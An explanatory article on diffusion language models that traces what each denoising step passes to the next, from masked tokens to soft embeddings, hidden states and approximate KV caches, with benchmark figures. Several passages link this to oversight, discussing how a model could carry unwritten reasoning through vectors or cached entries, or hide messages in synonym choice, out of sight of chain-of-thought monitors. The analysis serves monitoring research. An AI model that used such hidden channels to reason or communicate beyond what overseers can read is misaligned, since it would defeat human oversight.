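# What diffusion language models carry from one denoising step to the next

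## What passes from one denoising step to the next?

A diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by revising it. It starts with a block of noise. On each pass, the network processes the whole block and replaces some of the noise with better guesses, until the block reads as text. Researchers took the method from image generation, where a model starts with random pixels and removes a little noise at a time. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, put the turning point for text in 2024. Companies have since released several large systems, including Inception's Mercury 2, NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion and Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma. All of these run one network many times over the same stretch of text, but diffusion designs differ in what one run passes to the next.

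### Tokens, vectors and probabilities

Every language model, diffusion or not, handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, and DiffusionGemma's has about 262,000. A table assigns each token an embedding, which is a list of D numbers (a vector). The embeddings go through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other positions in the text to each position, and the layer then transforms it. The vector that the layers produce at a position is its hidden state.

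After the last layer, a projection turns the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Sampling then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature below one makes likely tokens even more likely. Each position therefore starts as a token, is turned into numbers that a person cannot read directly, and ends as a token again.

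Most language models in use are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right:

$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor takes one pass of the network, so a thousand tokens take a thousand passes, and a token is never revised once written. A diffusion model instead refines a canvas, a fixed block of token positions, over T denoising steps. One denoising step is one pass of the network over the whole canvas, followed by an update of the canvas. The number of steps does not have to grow with the number of tokens. DiffusionGemma uses a canvas of 256 positions and at most 48 steps (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). Every position can draw on every other, including those to its right, so the end of a paragraph can influence its beginning. For longer texts, the model finishes one canvas,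 appends it to the prompt and starts a new one, so it is autoregressive from canvas to canvas.

### What noise means for text

To train such a model, developers damage finished text by a known amount and have the network predict the original. To generate text, the model reverses the damage. For images, the damage is Gaussian noise, small random numbers drawn from a bell curve and added to each pixel. This does not work directly on tokens, because token number 5,000 plus 0.3 is not a token, and token number 5,001 may be an unrelated word.

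Masked diffusion replaces tokens with a mask symbol. At noise level t, each token independently stays unchanged with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise becomes a mask, so "the cat sat on the mat" might become "the ▢ sat on ▢ mat". Generation starts from a sequence made up entirely of masks. In the basic version, a mask that has been filled in stays filled in, but some later samplers mask doubtful tokens again so that the model can predict them afresh.

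Random-token noise, which researchers call uniform-state diffusion, has no blanks. The damaged token at position i equals v with probability

$$\kappa_t\,[v = x_0^i] + (1-\kappa_t)\,\frac{1}{V}$$

where $x_0^i$ is the original token, V is the size of the vocabulary, the bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if not, and $\kappa_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise grows. The sentence might now be "the invoice sat on green mat". DiffusionGemma uses this noise and starts each canvas from 256 random tokens. Every position stays open to revision. The price is that noise and decisions look alike on a half-finished canvas, and the network has to work out from context which words do not belong. Someone reading over its shoulder has the same difficulty.

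Continuous diffusion keeps the Gaussian recipe and applies it to vectors that stand for text, often the embeddings:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here x is the clean vector and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Adding noise moves the vector for "cat" to a point that doesn't correspond to any word, so at the end of generation the system needs a rounding step to turn vectors back into tokens, for instance by looking up the nearest embedding.

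### The loop

All these designs run the same loop. Let $c_n$ be the carried state after step n: everything that one denoising step hands to the next. Then

$$(h_n,\; p_n) = \text{Network}(c_{n-1},\, \text{prompt},\, n)$$

$$c_n = \text{Update}(c_{n-1},\, h_n,\, p_n,\, \text{random draws})$$

where $h_n$ stands for the hidden states and $p_n$ for the model's clean estimate, its present guess at the finished text (or at the finished vectors, in continuous diffusion). The network takes in the carried state and computes; an update rule turns the outcome into the next carried state; after T rounds the system reads off the text. Papers on diffusion usually label steps by noise level, which runs down from 1 to 0, so their "later" t often means an earlier step. The count here runs forward.

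DiffusionGemma processes the prompt once, stores the results, and reuses them at every denoising step. These stored values don't change during the loop, so they carry no information from one step to the next.

Whatever the update leaves out of $c_n$ is lost unless the network can compute it again. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 + 5, and the middle layers compute 102 in the first pass, but the update leaves the answer blank for now. The second pass still has the 17 and the 6 and can multiply again, but it starts where the first pass did, with the addition still to do. If the update instead overwrites a word with a random token, the next pass cannot recover the original word and can at best guess it. The probabilities behind a chosen word are lost in the same way, which *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) calls the sampling wall.

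The carried state is also how the choice made at one position affects the others. Designs that sample tokens usually sample each position independently, given the current canvas. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where one position seems to have been sampled as part of "she sells" and its neighbor as part of "they sell". Neither choice can affect the other position until the next step, when both words are on the canvas.

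What goes into $c_n$ matters for oversight because a model can use its steps for reasoning, and an overseer can read only what the model writes. Autoregressive reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can have another model check that text for signs of misuse or misaligned aims. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain why the text is worth checking. In an ordinary transformer, results from the late layers can return to the early layers only as tokens, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to be written out. A diffusion model returns to its early layers at every step. If only tokens return, an overseer who saves every canvas has everything that was passed to the next step. If vectors return too, a step may use results that were computed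 in the previous step but never written down. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, raise the possibility that such a model weighs several options for a word with no sign of it in its chain of thought. Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation with no interpretable stage, measures how much room a model has for this unwritten reasoning. It depends on what counts as interpretable. The usual starting point, which *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also discusses, is to count chain-of-thought tokens as interpretable and hidden states as not. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that a text diffusion model may score as well as an ordinary one on this measure and yet lack the laid-out argument that a chain of thought often provides.

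### Five kinds of carried state

Plain masked diffusion carries tokens and masks and nothing else, a token-only state. An example is MDLM, the model that Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) present in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Take a step that lowers the noise from level t to level s. For each masked position the network produces a probability $x_\theta(v)$ for every token v. The position then stays masked with probability

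$$\frac{1-\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_t}$$

and becomes token v with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_s-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\;x_\theta(v)$$

The update copies the tokens already in place and discards the hidden states and probabilities, so the next pass receives only the new row of tokens and masks. LLaDA, a larger masked model, runs a similar loop but fills in the blanks where its confidence is highest. It also carries forward a row of tokens and masks.

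A state made only of tokens holds little information. Choosing one token out of 262,000 takes about 18 bits, so a canvas of 256 tokens can hold roughly 4,600 bits. A vector of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 16,000 bits at a single position. A vector that repeats the model's guess at a word uses very little of that room, but the difference in capacity is why a state that includes vectors of real numbers (a dense state) needs separate treatment.

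DiffusionGemma carries tokens plus a vector made from word probabilities. Each canvas opens with random tokens and a matrix S of zeros, one row per position. At every step, as Engels and colleagues set out, a small extra network transforms S, and the model adds the outcome to the embeddings of the canvas tokens. The transformer then computes logits, and the sampler divides them by a temperature $\tau$ that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps. From there the logits $\ell_n$ go two ways. The sampler draws a candidate token at each position, keeps it where the probability is concentrated on few tokens, and puts a fresh random token where it is not. Separately, the model computes

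$$S_n = \text{softmax}(\ell_n / \tau_n)\, W_E$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding table. Each row of $S_n$ is a soft embedding, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. If a position gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, its row is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "dog". The canvas will show one of the two words, or a random one, while the row keeps a trace of both. Feeding the last step's clean estimate back in like this is known as self-conditioning, and Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes the vector as a memory of the model's earlier predictions and confidence. A related design, soft-masking, which *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) examines, applies the idea to masked diffusion: a position that is still masked enters the next pass as a blend of the mask's own embedding and an average over the embeddings of the likeliest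 tokens.

Jo and colleagues carry tokens plus a hidden state. In their Loopholing models the vector $h_n$ that the transformer has just computed goes straight into the next pass:

$$e_n = E(z_{n-1}) + \text{LN}(h_{n-1}), \quad h_n = f(e_n), \quad p_n = \text{softmax}(g(h_n))$$

Here z is the canvas, E looks up embeddings, LN rescales the vector to a standard size, f is the transformer and g is the projection to logits. The vector h starts at zero. Loopholing considered passing on the probabilities $p_n$ but chose $h_n$, because $p_n$ has one number per vocabulary entry and is usually far longer than a hidden state. Loopholing's vector skips the softmax and the embedding table, which pull DiffusionGemma's vector toward the embeddings of likely words.

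Continuous diffusion models carry only noisy vectors from one step to the next, not tokens. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach from Diffusion-LM, which brought diffusion over embeddings to text generation, to recent systems such as ELF. ELF uses flow matching, a close relative of Gaussian diffusion in which the network learns how to move a point from noise toward data. Its state remains a set of vectors in embedding space until a final mapping produces the tokens, although one could round the vectors to the nearest words at any step. The vectors don't have to be embeddings, and TESS 2 instead carries a noisy score for each token in the vocabulary.

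The remaining designs carry only compressed vectors. LD4LG, also in the survey by Li and colleagues, uses a pretrained language model as an autoencoder, in which one network compresses text into a small set of vectors and another turns such vectors back into text. Diffusion operates only on the compressed vectors. Cola-DLM, a newer system, works similarly. Its diffusion model determines the overall meaning of a block, and a decoder then turns that meaning into words. Because a compressed vector need not represent any single word, looking up the nearest embedding no longer reveals much. To see what the tenth step held, one would have to run the decoder on vectors that are still partly noise, which it was not designed for.

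## What does masked diffusion keep, and what must it recompute?

Plain masked diffusion passes only tokens and masks from one denoising step to the next. Two open models from 2025 are examples. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA from scratch. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, took the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and continued training them as a masked diffusion model. Kuleshov and colleagues list larger systems that followed, LLaDA versions with up to 100 billion parameters and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion with up to 35 billion. These write in blocks of 32 and 16 tokens, respectively, and can revise tokens after writing them, but they still fill in masks with the most confident guesses first, much as the original LLaDA does.

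### One step on a short sentence

Suppose the canvas has six positions and the sampler takes three steps, filling two positions at each. After the first step the canvas reads "▢ cat ▢ on ▢ ▢". The second step begins with a pass of the network over the prompt and the canvas, which gives every vocabulary token a probability at every mask. With invented numbers, the step might go like this:

| Position | Canvas before | Likeliest token | Runner-up | Canvas after |
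|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ | the (0.90) | a (0.06) | the |
| 2 | cat | | | cat |
| 3 | ▢ | sat (0.60) | slept (0.30) | ▢ |
| 4 | on | | | on |
| 5 | ▢ | the (0.95) | a (0.03) | the |
| 6 | ▢ | mat (0.40) | sofa (0.35) | ▢ |

LLaDA picks the most likely token at each mask, ranks these guesses by probability and keeps as many as the schedule allows, here two. The sampler then discards the hidden states of all six positions in every layer, along with the predictions that "sat" was more likely than "slept" and that "mat" and "sofa" were almost equally likely. The third pass receives "the cat ▢ on the ▢" and must recompute the predictions for both masks.

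MDLM chooses at random which masks to fill. Let t be the share of positions that are masks before the step and s the share afterwards. With $\alpha_t = 1-t$, each mask stays a mask with probability s/t. In the example, t is 2/3 and s is 1/3, so each mask has a 0.5 chance of being filled, and position 3 becomes "sat" with probability 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. LLaDA uses its ranking instead of random choice because the ranking works better. According to *MDPO* (2025), a paper on the gap between how masked models train and how they generate, random choice matches LLaDA's training but performs poorly in practice.

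How much does a model lose by forgetting its hidden states at every step? Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, give a partial answer. They study a sampler that picks positions at random, and they bound the gap (the KL divergence) between the text it generates and real text:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{2^{\lceil \log_2 s_{\max} \rceil} - 1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} I(X^{(i)}; X^{(-i)}) \;+\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}$$

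Here L is the length of the text, $s_{\max}$ is the largest number of tokens the sampler fills in one step, and I measures how much the rest of the text reveals about token i. The last term is the network's prediction error. With steps of equal size, the first term shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and Li and Cai prove that this rate is close to the best possible.

The first term comes from filling several positions at once without letting them affect each other. If the sampler fills one token per step, $s_{\max}$ is 1 and this term is zero. A perfect predictor that fills one token at a time therefore loses nothing by dropping its hidden states, since it can compute the right probabilities from the tokens alone. Any error caused by dropping them must be part of $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. A real network has a fixed number of layers, and on a hard problem one pass may not be enough to reach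 the right probabilities.

### An unchanged canvas gives an unchanged prediction

The network's prediction $p_\theta$ takes in the prompt and the canvas and nothing else, not even the step number. Nie and colleagues explain why it can do without. Training hides tokens at random, whatever they say, so the pattern of masks holds no clue to the missing words. All the evidence lies in the revealed tokens and their positions:

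$$q(x_0^i \mid x_t) = p_{\text{data}}(x_0^i \mid x_t^{\text{UM}})$$

where $x_t^{\text{UM}}$ stands for the unmasked tokens. Sahoo and colleagues checked this on web text. They trained MDLM with and without the noise level as an input, and the two versions predicted text about equally well.

Two runs with the same prompt that reach the same canvas by different routes therefore get the same probabilities from there on. An overseer with the weights and a saved canvas can rerun the pass and recover every hidden state the model computed at that step, apart from rounding differences.

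MDLM saves time by skipping the network when a step fills no mask, which happens often under the random rule in the early steps of a long schedule. The canvas is then unchanged, so the sampler reuses the last prediction and makes new random draws. A canvas of 1,024 tokens can pass through at most 1,024 different states that still contain a mask, so even a schedule of 4,096 steps needs at most 1,024 network passes. SEDD, an earlier diffusion model, cannot take this shortcut because its network takes the noise level as an input.

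### Why the autoregressive cache has no exact counterpart

Autoregressive models reuse far more of their earlier work. In each attention layer, every position computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. A position compares its query with the keys of the positions it can look at, and then averages their values, with more weight on the closer matches. In an autoregressive model a position can look only at itself and at earlier positions. The key and value at position j in layer l therefore depend on the text up to j and on nothing after it:

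$$(k_j^{(l)}, v_j^{(l)}) = F_l(x_1, \dots, x_j)$$

When an autoregressive model writes token j + 1, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model can store them in a KV cache and reuse them in every later pass. Leaving the prompt aside, a model writing 1,000 tokens processes 1,000 positions in total with the cache, compared with 500,500 (1 + 2 + ... + 1,000) without it. The cache saves computation but adds no information, because anyone with the text and the weights can recompute it.

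The cache entries include results that never appear in the text. If the middle layers at position 5 compute a number, position 500 can read it from the cache, but only in layers above the one that computed it.

Masked diffusion can't reuse most of its keys and values exactly from one step to the next, because each position attends to all the others. Filling one mask changes the keys and values at that position in the first layer and at every position from the second layer up. In LLaDA this includes the prompt, because prompt positions also attend to the response being generated. Nie and colleagues call LLaDA incompatible with KV caching.

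Recomputation makes sampling much slower. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) cites timings for 1,024-token samples of 752 seconds for a standard masked model and 33 seconds for EsoLM, a variant whose finished tokens attend only to earlier ones so that it can use a cache. EsoLM's text was worse, with a generative perplexity of 48.86 against 36.48. (Generative perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, so lower is better.) Models that write in blocks can cache finished blocks exactly, and approximate methods reuse cache entries inside a block even though the canvas has changed.

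### How much fits on a canvas

Each position on a masked canvas holds one of V tokens or a mask. A canvas of C positions can therefore take $(V+1)^C$ forms and carry at most

$$C \cdot \log_2(V+1) \text{ bits,}$$

while a vector of d numbers at each position, with b bits per number, can carry up to

$$C \cdot d \cdot b \text{ bits.}$$

The web-text model that He and colleagues evaluate has 1,024 positions, a vocabulary of about 50,000 and hidden states of 768 numbers. At 15.6 bits per position, its canvas can hold about 16,000 bits (two kilobytes). At 16 bits per number, the hidden states from a single layer take up about 12.6 million bits, nearly 800 times as many.

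Early in a run the canvas holds much less than its maximum. With k tokens revealed, the limit is

$$\log_2\binom{C}{k} + k\,\log_2 V$$

where the first part counts the possible choices of positions and the second the possible words. With 32 tokens revealed out of 1,024, that gives about 200 bits for the positions and 500 for the words.

The canvas can carry at most 16,000 bits, and most of them go to spelling out the answer. That limit includes any message a model could hide in its choice between synonyms. A few bits can still matter a great deal. One correct digit in a Sudoku grid takes just over three bits and may determine several other cells. But a masked model cannot pass on its hidden states, or even its full list of probabilities for each blank, because they don't fit in the canvas.

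### What persists anyway

A plan can persist from one step to the next without being stored if each pass computes it again. Suppose the network, given "the cat ▢ on the ▢", computes a plan to end the sentence with a rhyme. If the canvas stays the same, the next pass computes exactly the same plan. If the sampler fills a gap with a word that fits the plan, the next pass will probably compute it again, now with more evidence for it. A word that doesn't fit may lead to a different plan. But when a chain of reasoning is too long for one pass, as with 17 × 6 + 5, the network must leave an intermediate result on the canvas.

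Dream writes intermediate results into its answers to Countdown, an arithmetic game. Asked to reach 41 from 81, 84, 82 and 42, it writes "82-81=1,84-1=83,83-42=41", and any later pass can read the 1 and the 83 from the canvas. Ye and colleagues report that Dream scored 16.0 on this game, against 6.2 for Qwen2.5 7B, the model it started from. Dream also scored higher on Sudoku, 81.0 to 21.0 (the sample puzzle is a four-by-four grid), and on planning a trip between cities, 17.8 to 3.6. A token-only state evidently leaves room for a good deal of planning, but we can't tell from these scores how much came from plans the network recomputed and how much from results it wrote down.

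The order in which a sampler fills positions matters a lot. In experiments by He and colleagues, small masked models trained on logic puzzles filled positions either at random or in order of the model's confidence. Accuracy on Sudoku rose from 12.1% with random picks to 80.2% with confident ones. It rose from 26.6% to 96.9% on Zebra puzzles, where the solver matches people to attributes from a list of clues, and from 17.9% to 27.3% on Countdown. The gain required no state beyond the canvas. It likely came from filling in high-confidence digits first, which narrows the choices for the remaining cells.

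Choosing by confidence also makes the pattern of masks informative, since a position that stays masked for several rounds is one where the model was less sure than elsewhere. Later passes receive this pattern as part of their input. Under MDLM's random rule, the pattern is random and doesn't reflect confidence. Even under LLaDA's rule, a network with standard training probably makes little use of the pattern, because the masks it saw in training were placed at random and carried no such information. Training on the model's own runs could change that.

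### Samplers that take tokens back

MDLM never changes a token once it has filled it in. LLaDA does the same, though Nie and colleagues confusingly call its rule low-confidence remasking. At each step, the sampler provisionally fills every blank and then masks the least confident guesses again. It gives tokens kept from earlier steps a confidence of 1, so only new guesses can be masked again. A wrong token kept at step two therefore stays in the final text, and every later pass uses it as input.

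*MDPO* identifies this as a limitation and proposes running confidence remasking. The sampler stores the highest confidence each position has reached, and at each step it masks the positions where this value is lowest, including ones it filled long before. It therefore carries one number per position from step to step, in addition to the tokens. The network doesn't receive these numbers as input, so they affect it only through the choice of masks. *MDPO* reports consistent gains from this method, both for LLaDA as released and for the paper's own fine-tuned version.

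*Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) goes further by remasking tokens in a loop. In its test on LLaDA with 32-token answers, the ordinary sampler first fills 28 positions. Each of the next 32 steps remasks the tokens the model is least confident in and fills the same number of positions. That number is one on Countdown and four on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The ordinary sampler then fills the remaining positions.

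Remasking removes the limit on how many times the canvas can change, so a run can continue for as long as its developer likes. Kuleshov and colleagues measured the effect of the extra steps with MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles human text. Remasking diffusion improved from 0.40 at 1,024 steps to 0.66 at 4,096, compared with 0.04 for plain masked diffusion and 0.76 for an autoregressive model.

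An overseer who wants to reconstruct a run must save more if the model can remask tokens. If tokens never change, the finished text and a record of when each position was filled are enough to rebuild the canvas at every step. With remasking, a word can appear, influence several passes and be removed before the end. The overseer then needs a copy of the canvas from every step, though each copy is still readable text with gaps.

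### Masked positions as latent tokens

Masked diffusion predicts every masked position in a single pass, even when the sampler will fill only one of them at that step. The other positions, which He and colleagues call latent tokens, also produce hidden states, and the position about to be filled can use these through attention.

To see whether latent tokens matter, He and colleagues trained a version in which a masked position could look only at the revealed tokens and at itself. With both versions filling the most confident positions first, accuracy fell on all three puzzles:

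| Task | Standard masked model | Masked positions cut off from each other |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Zebra | 96.9% | 71.5% |
| Countdown | 27.3% | 18.4% |

The cut-off version performed worse, but it also used less computation, processing 52 to 60 percent as many positions. The models were small, with 6 to 22 million parameters on these tasks. He and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes two effects, because masked positions add both computation and training signal.

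In a further experiment, He and colleagues added latent tokens at generation time without retraining the model. They could do this by rearranging the blanks, because a masked position in EsoLM can attend to the masked positions placed before it in the input. As they added more latent tokens, generative perplexity fell from about 48 to about 40, approaching the standard model's 36.48. Adding them also usually raised accuracy on puzzles, though a model trained directly on partly filled Sudoku grids showed no strong trend.

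He et al. compare latent tokens to reasoning in continuous vectors, where a model passes along hidden states instead of written thoughts. The comparison holds only within a single pass. Once the sampler has written its token, it discards the predictions for all the other positions, which start the next step from the same mask embedding, distinguished only by their place in the text. Latent tokens therefore let a pass do more computation in parallel but don't make it deeper, and only the token the sampler wrote carries work to the next step.

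Tests on autoregressive models offer a clue about what these positions compute. He and colleagues gave such models latent tokens by training them to predict all the remaining tokens at once while still writing from left to right. Accuracy on Sudoku puzzles rose from 5.5% to 53.6%. On a larger, 36-by-36 Sudoku, they trained the same architecture to predict only the next token. The extra positions still took part in every pass, but adding more of them made the results worse. Blank positions seem to help when training pushes them to guess their own missing words. Those guesses are easy to read out by applying the model's usual final projection at each blank, though a hidden state that holds a guess may also hold other information.

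## Do approximate caches carry computation between steps?

LLaDA recomputes everything at every step. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) reports that it performs best when it takes as many steps as there are tokens to write, so a 1,024-token answer needs 1,024 full passes. In a test on math problems with a long prompt, one such answer took 266 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Fast-dLLM*, 2026). The work grows with the cube of the answer's length, while for an autoregressive model with an exact cache it grows only with the square.

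Most of this recomputation returns almost the same numbers as the step before. Engineers therefore save keys and values, and sometimes hidden states, and reuse them in later steps, which introduces a small error. A saved value computed from an earlier version of the canvas is called a stale entry. The methods below reuse stale entries in trained models without retraining them. With these methods, the weights and a saved canvas are no longer enough to reproduce the next pass, as they are in plain masked diffusion.

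### How far cached values drift

Wu and colleagues compared LLaDA's keys and values across the steps of a run using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Between neighboring steps, the similarity was close to 1 for both the prompt and a block of masks at the end of the canvas. Between distant steps, the prompt's similarity dropped toward 0.84, the bottom of their scale.

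Keys and values drift unevenly between steps. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *dKV-Cache*, tracked a 128-token run and found that a position's key and value change most at the step where a word replaces the mask, then settle. The keys and values of positions that are still masked keep changing. Nguyen-Tri, Ranjan and Shen (2025), in *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs*, found that drift grows with depth and is smallest for the words that receive the most attention. The growth with depth makes sense, because each further layer mixes in more of the changing canvas.

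Value vectors tend to move further after the model writes words it was uncertain about. *EntropyCache* (Cheong, Son et al., 2026) followed LLaDA through 256 steps on one math problem, recording at each step how uncertain the model had been about the words it had just written and how far the value vectors then moved. The rank correlation between the two was 0.644, and the paper reports that a larger study, with 64 samples from each of four benchmarks, confirms the pattern. The vectors for some words kept drifting for many steps after the sampler wrote those words.

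These measurements explain why reuse works, but they can't show what a stale entry holds. A vector with a similarity of 0.99 has barely changed, yet the remaining difference could still matter to a later layer, and none of these measurements tests whether it does.

### When each method refreshes

Fast-dLLM splits the canvas into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and writes them from left to right. Before it starts a block, it runs the whole network and stores the keys and values of everything to the left. Each step within the block reads these stored entries and computes only the block and the masks after it. The DualCache variant stores the later masks too, so each step computes only the block. Once the block is full, the method recomputes everything in a pass that also serves as a decoding step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the cache alone raised LLaDA's speed from 6.7 to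 21.2 tokens per second with 256-token answers, while accuracy went from 79.3% to 79.5%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the speed-up was only 1.3 times, and accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.6%.

dKV-Cache stores a position's entries only after the sampler has written a word there, and it waits one extra step. The reason is that in the pass that chooses the word, the position still enters the network as a mask, so its key and value describe a mask. The next pass computes them from the word itself, and the method keeps those. Masked positions get fresh entries at every step, and every eight steps on LLaDA the method recomputes the whole cache. When Ma and colleagues removed the one-step delay, accuracy collapsed to nearly zero as the share of reused entries grew. With it, LLaDA's speed on GSM8K went from 14.3 to 27.5 tokens per second and its accuracy from 77.6% to 78.9%. On GPQA,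 a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 30.8% to 28.1% at 2.4 times the speed.

Another version of dKV-Cache never refreshes the prompt's entries. This is useful when the prompt is long. On GPQA with five worked examples in the prompt, Dream ran 10 times faster, and its accuracy fell from 36.8% to 35.3%.

dLLM-Cache treats the prompt as static and the response as slowly changing, and Nguyen-Tri and colleagues class it among the methods that refresh on a fixed schedule. In their test on GSM8K with 512-token answers, it made LLaDA-1.5 6.5 times faster, with accuracy of 81.0% against 81.4%. Its gain was smaller in *d²Cache* (2025), which reports an average speed-up of 1.7 times for Dream on 1,024-token answers.

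Elastic-Cache (Nguyen-Tri and colleagues) refreshes its cache when attention weights change enough during the run. At each step it computes a window of the leftmost masks, plus the few words that received the most attention in the previous step. At every layer it compares those words' attention weights with their values from that step. If the cosine similarity falls below 0.9, it recomputes all positions from the next layer to the top, starting from hidden states it saved earlier. On GSM8K with 512-token answers, it sped up LLaDA-1.5 from 2.6 to 117.2 tokens per second with no change in accuracy (81.35%). On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, accuracy with 256-token answers dropped from 43.3% to 36.6%.

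EntropyCache uses a check that takes less computation. After each step, it computes the entropy of the probabilities behind each newly written token. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one token has all the probability. If the highest entropy exceeds 1.5, the next pass recomputes everything. Otherwise, the pass computes only the current masks and up to 64 of the most recently written tokens. On average across four math and coding benchmarks, EntropyCache made LLaDA 15.2 times faster, with accuracy of 52.3% against 52.2% without it, and made Dream 26.4 times faster, with accuracy of 56.2% against 55.6%.

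Much of the largest speed-ups comes from something other than caching. Elastic-Cache, EntropyCache and the full version of Fast-dLLM also fill several masks per step, typically every mask where the model gives one token a probability above 0.9. Cheong and colleagues reimplemented several methods in one codebase and ran them on LLaDA, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per second | Speed relative to parallel filling alone |
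|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step, no cache | 52.20% | 2.99 | 0.2× |
| Parallel filling, no cache | 52.86% | 12.46 | 1.0× |
| Fast-dLLM (DualCache) | 50.43% | 37.16 | 3.0× |
| Elastic-Cache | 52.02% | 26.97 | 2.2× |
| d²Cache | 50.97% | 39.06 | 3.1× |
| EntropyCache | 52.28% | 45.36 | 3.6× |

d²Cache, which is in the table, refreshes the positions that most influence the others. On these figures, caching makes LLaDA two to four times as fast and lowers its accuracy by at most a few points. Comparisons between the methods are less reliable, and each group got the best results with its own method. Elastic-Cache is slower than Fast-dLLM here, but Nguyen-Tri and colleagues found the reverse. They also found that LLaDA-1.5 scored 67.0% on GSM8K with dKV-Cache and 81.4% without a cache, although Ma and colleagues had found almost no loss with the original LLaDA.

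### Block diffusion makes the cache exact

Block diffusion avoids the approximation by changing the model. BD3-LM, a 2025 design, divides the text into blocks and generates them in order:

$$P(x) = \prod_{b=1}^{B} P(x^{(b)} \mid x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(b-1)})$$

The model generates each block by masked diffusion. A position can attend only to its own block and earlier ones, so a finished block's keys and values don't change as the model writes later blocks. The system caches them and reuses them for those blocks, as an autoregressive model does with single tokens. They carry no information beyond the finished text. Within the current block, the basic design recomputes everything at each step, so only tokens and masks pass between steps.

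Fast-dLLM on LLaDA also writes block by block, but LLaDA's earlier blocks attend to the masks after them, so their keys and values change as those masks are filled in. BD3-LM's cache is exact, but Ma and colleagues point out that the method roughly doubles the forward computation in training and fixes a left-to-right order between blocks. Fast-dLLM v2, a 7-billion-parameter block diffusion model, has an exact cache with the same drawbacks. DiffusionGemma works similarly with its 256-token canvases, though it also passes a soft embedding between steps within a canvas.

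### What a stale entry adds

None of these papers examines what a stale cache entry lets a model compute, so the following is an inference from how the methods work.

A stale entry can depend on things that the present canvas doesn't show. Suppose the canvas reads "the cat ▢ on the ▢". In one run the sampler wrote "cat" and "on" first, and the cache saved its entry for "cat" while both copies of "the" were still masks. In another run the two copies of "the" came first, so the saved entry for "cat" already reflects them. The two canvases are now identical, but the network reads different values for "cat" from the second layer up, and its next predictions can differ. In general, an entry that the method saved during step m is a function of the prompt and of every canvas up to that point:

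$$(k_j^{(l)}, v_j^{(l)}) = G_l(\text{prompt}, c_0, c_1, \dots, c_{m-1})$$

A cached entry can also preserve information that the sampler discarded. In the deeper layers, the entry for a masked position probably reflects the network's guesses for the missing word, such as "mat" at 0.40 and "sofa" at 0.35. DualCache keeps entries like this for the masks after the current block while it works on that block. If the sampler can also remove words, a removed word can keep influencing predictions through entries that the network computed while the word was on the canvas.

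The model is therefore no longer stateless, but the function above takes only the prompt and past canvases as input. An overseer who saves every canvas and logs which entries the method refreshed and when can replay the run and rebuild the cache, apart from rounding differences, though interpreting the cached vectors is harder.

### Why the extra memory does not add depth

Adding memory would matter much more if it let the model carry a chain of unwritten reasoning further at each step. It doesn't, as long as each layer reads only the entries that the same layer made. Layer l reads its saved keys and values during attention, and passes its output up to layer l + 1. A result can therefore move in only two ways without being written down:

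$$(\text{step } m, \text{ layer } l) \rightarrow (\text{step } m, \text{ layer } l+1)$$

$$(\text{step } m, \text{ layer } l) \rightarrow (\text{step } n, \text{ layer } l+1), \quad n > m$$

Information can move up one layer either within a pass or through the cache, which carries it over from an earlier step. A computation that starts from the input tokens therefore goes through each layer once, however many denoising steps that takes. Its result can return to the first layer only as a sampled token.

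In a 32-layer network, layers 1 to 12 could compute a partial result in step one, which layer 13 saves in its keys and values. In step two, layer 13 reads the saved entry, layers 13 to 24 build on it, and layer 25 saves the result. In step three, layer 25 reads that entry and the remaining layers finish the computation. The computation spans three steps but uses only 32 layers, the same number as a single pass. If it needs more, an intermediate result has to appear on the canvas.

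A stale entry could still make a model more capable by adding breadth. One step could work on one part of a problem and a later step on another, with the upper layers combining the two. The models in these tests had no training that rewarded this, but training a model with a stale cache switched on, for example by reinforcement learning on long answers, would reward it.

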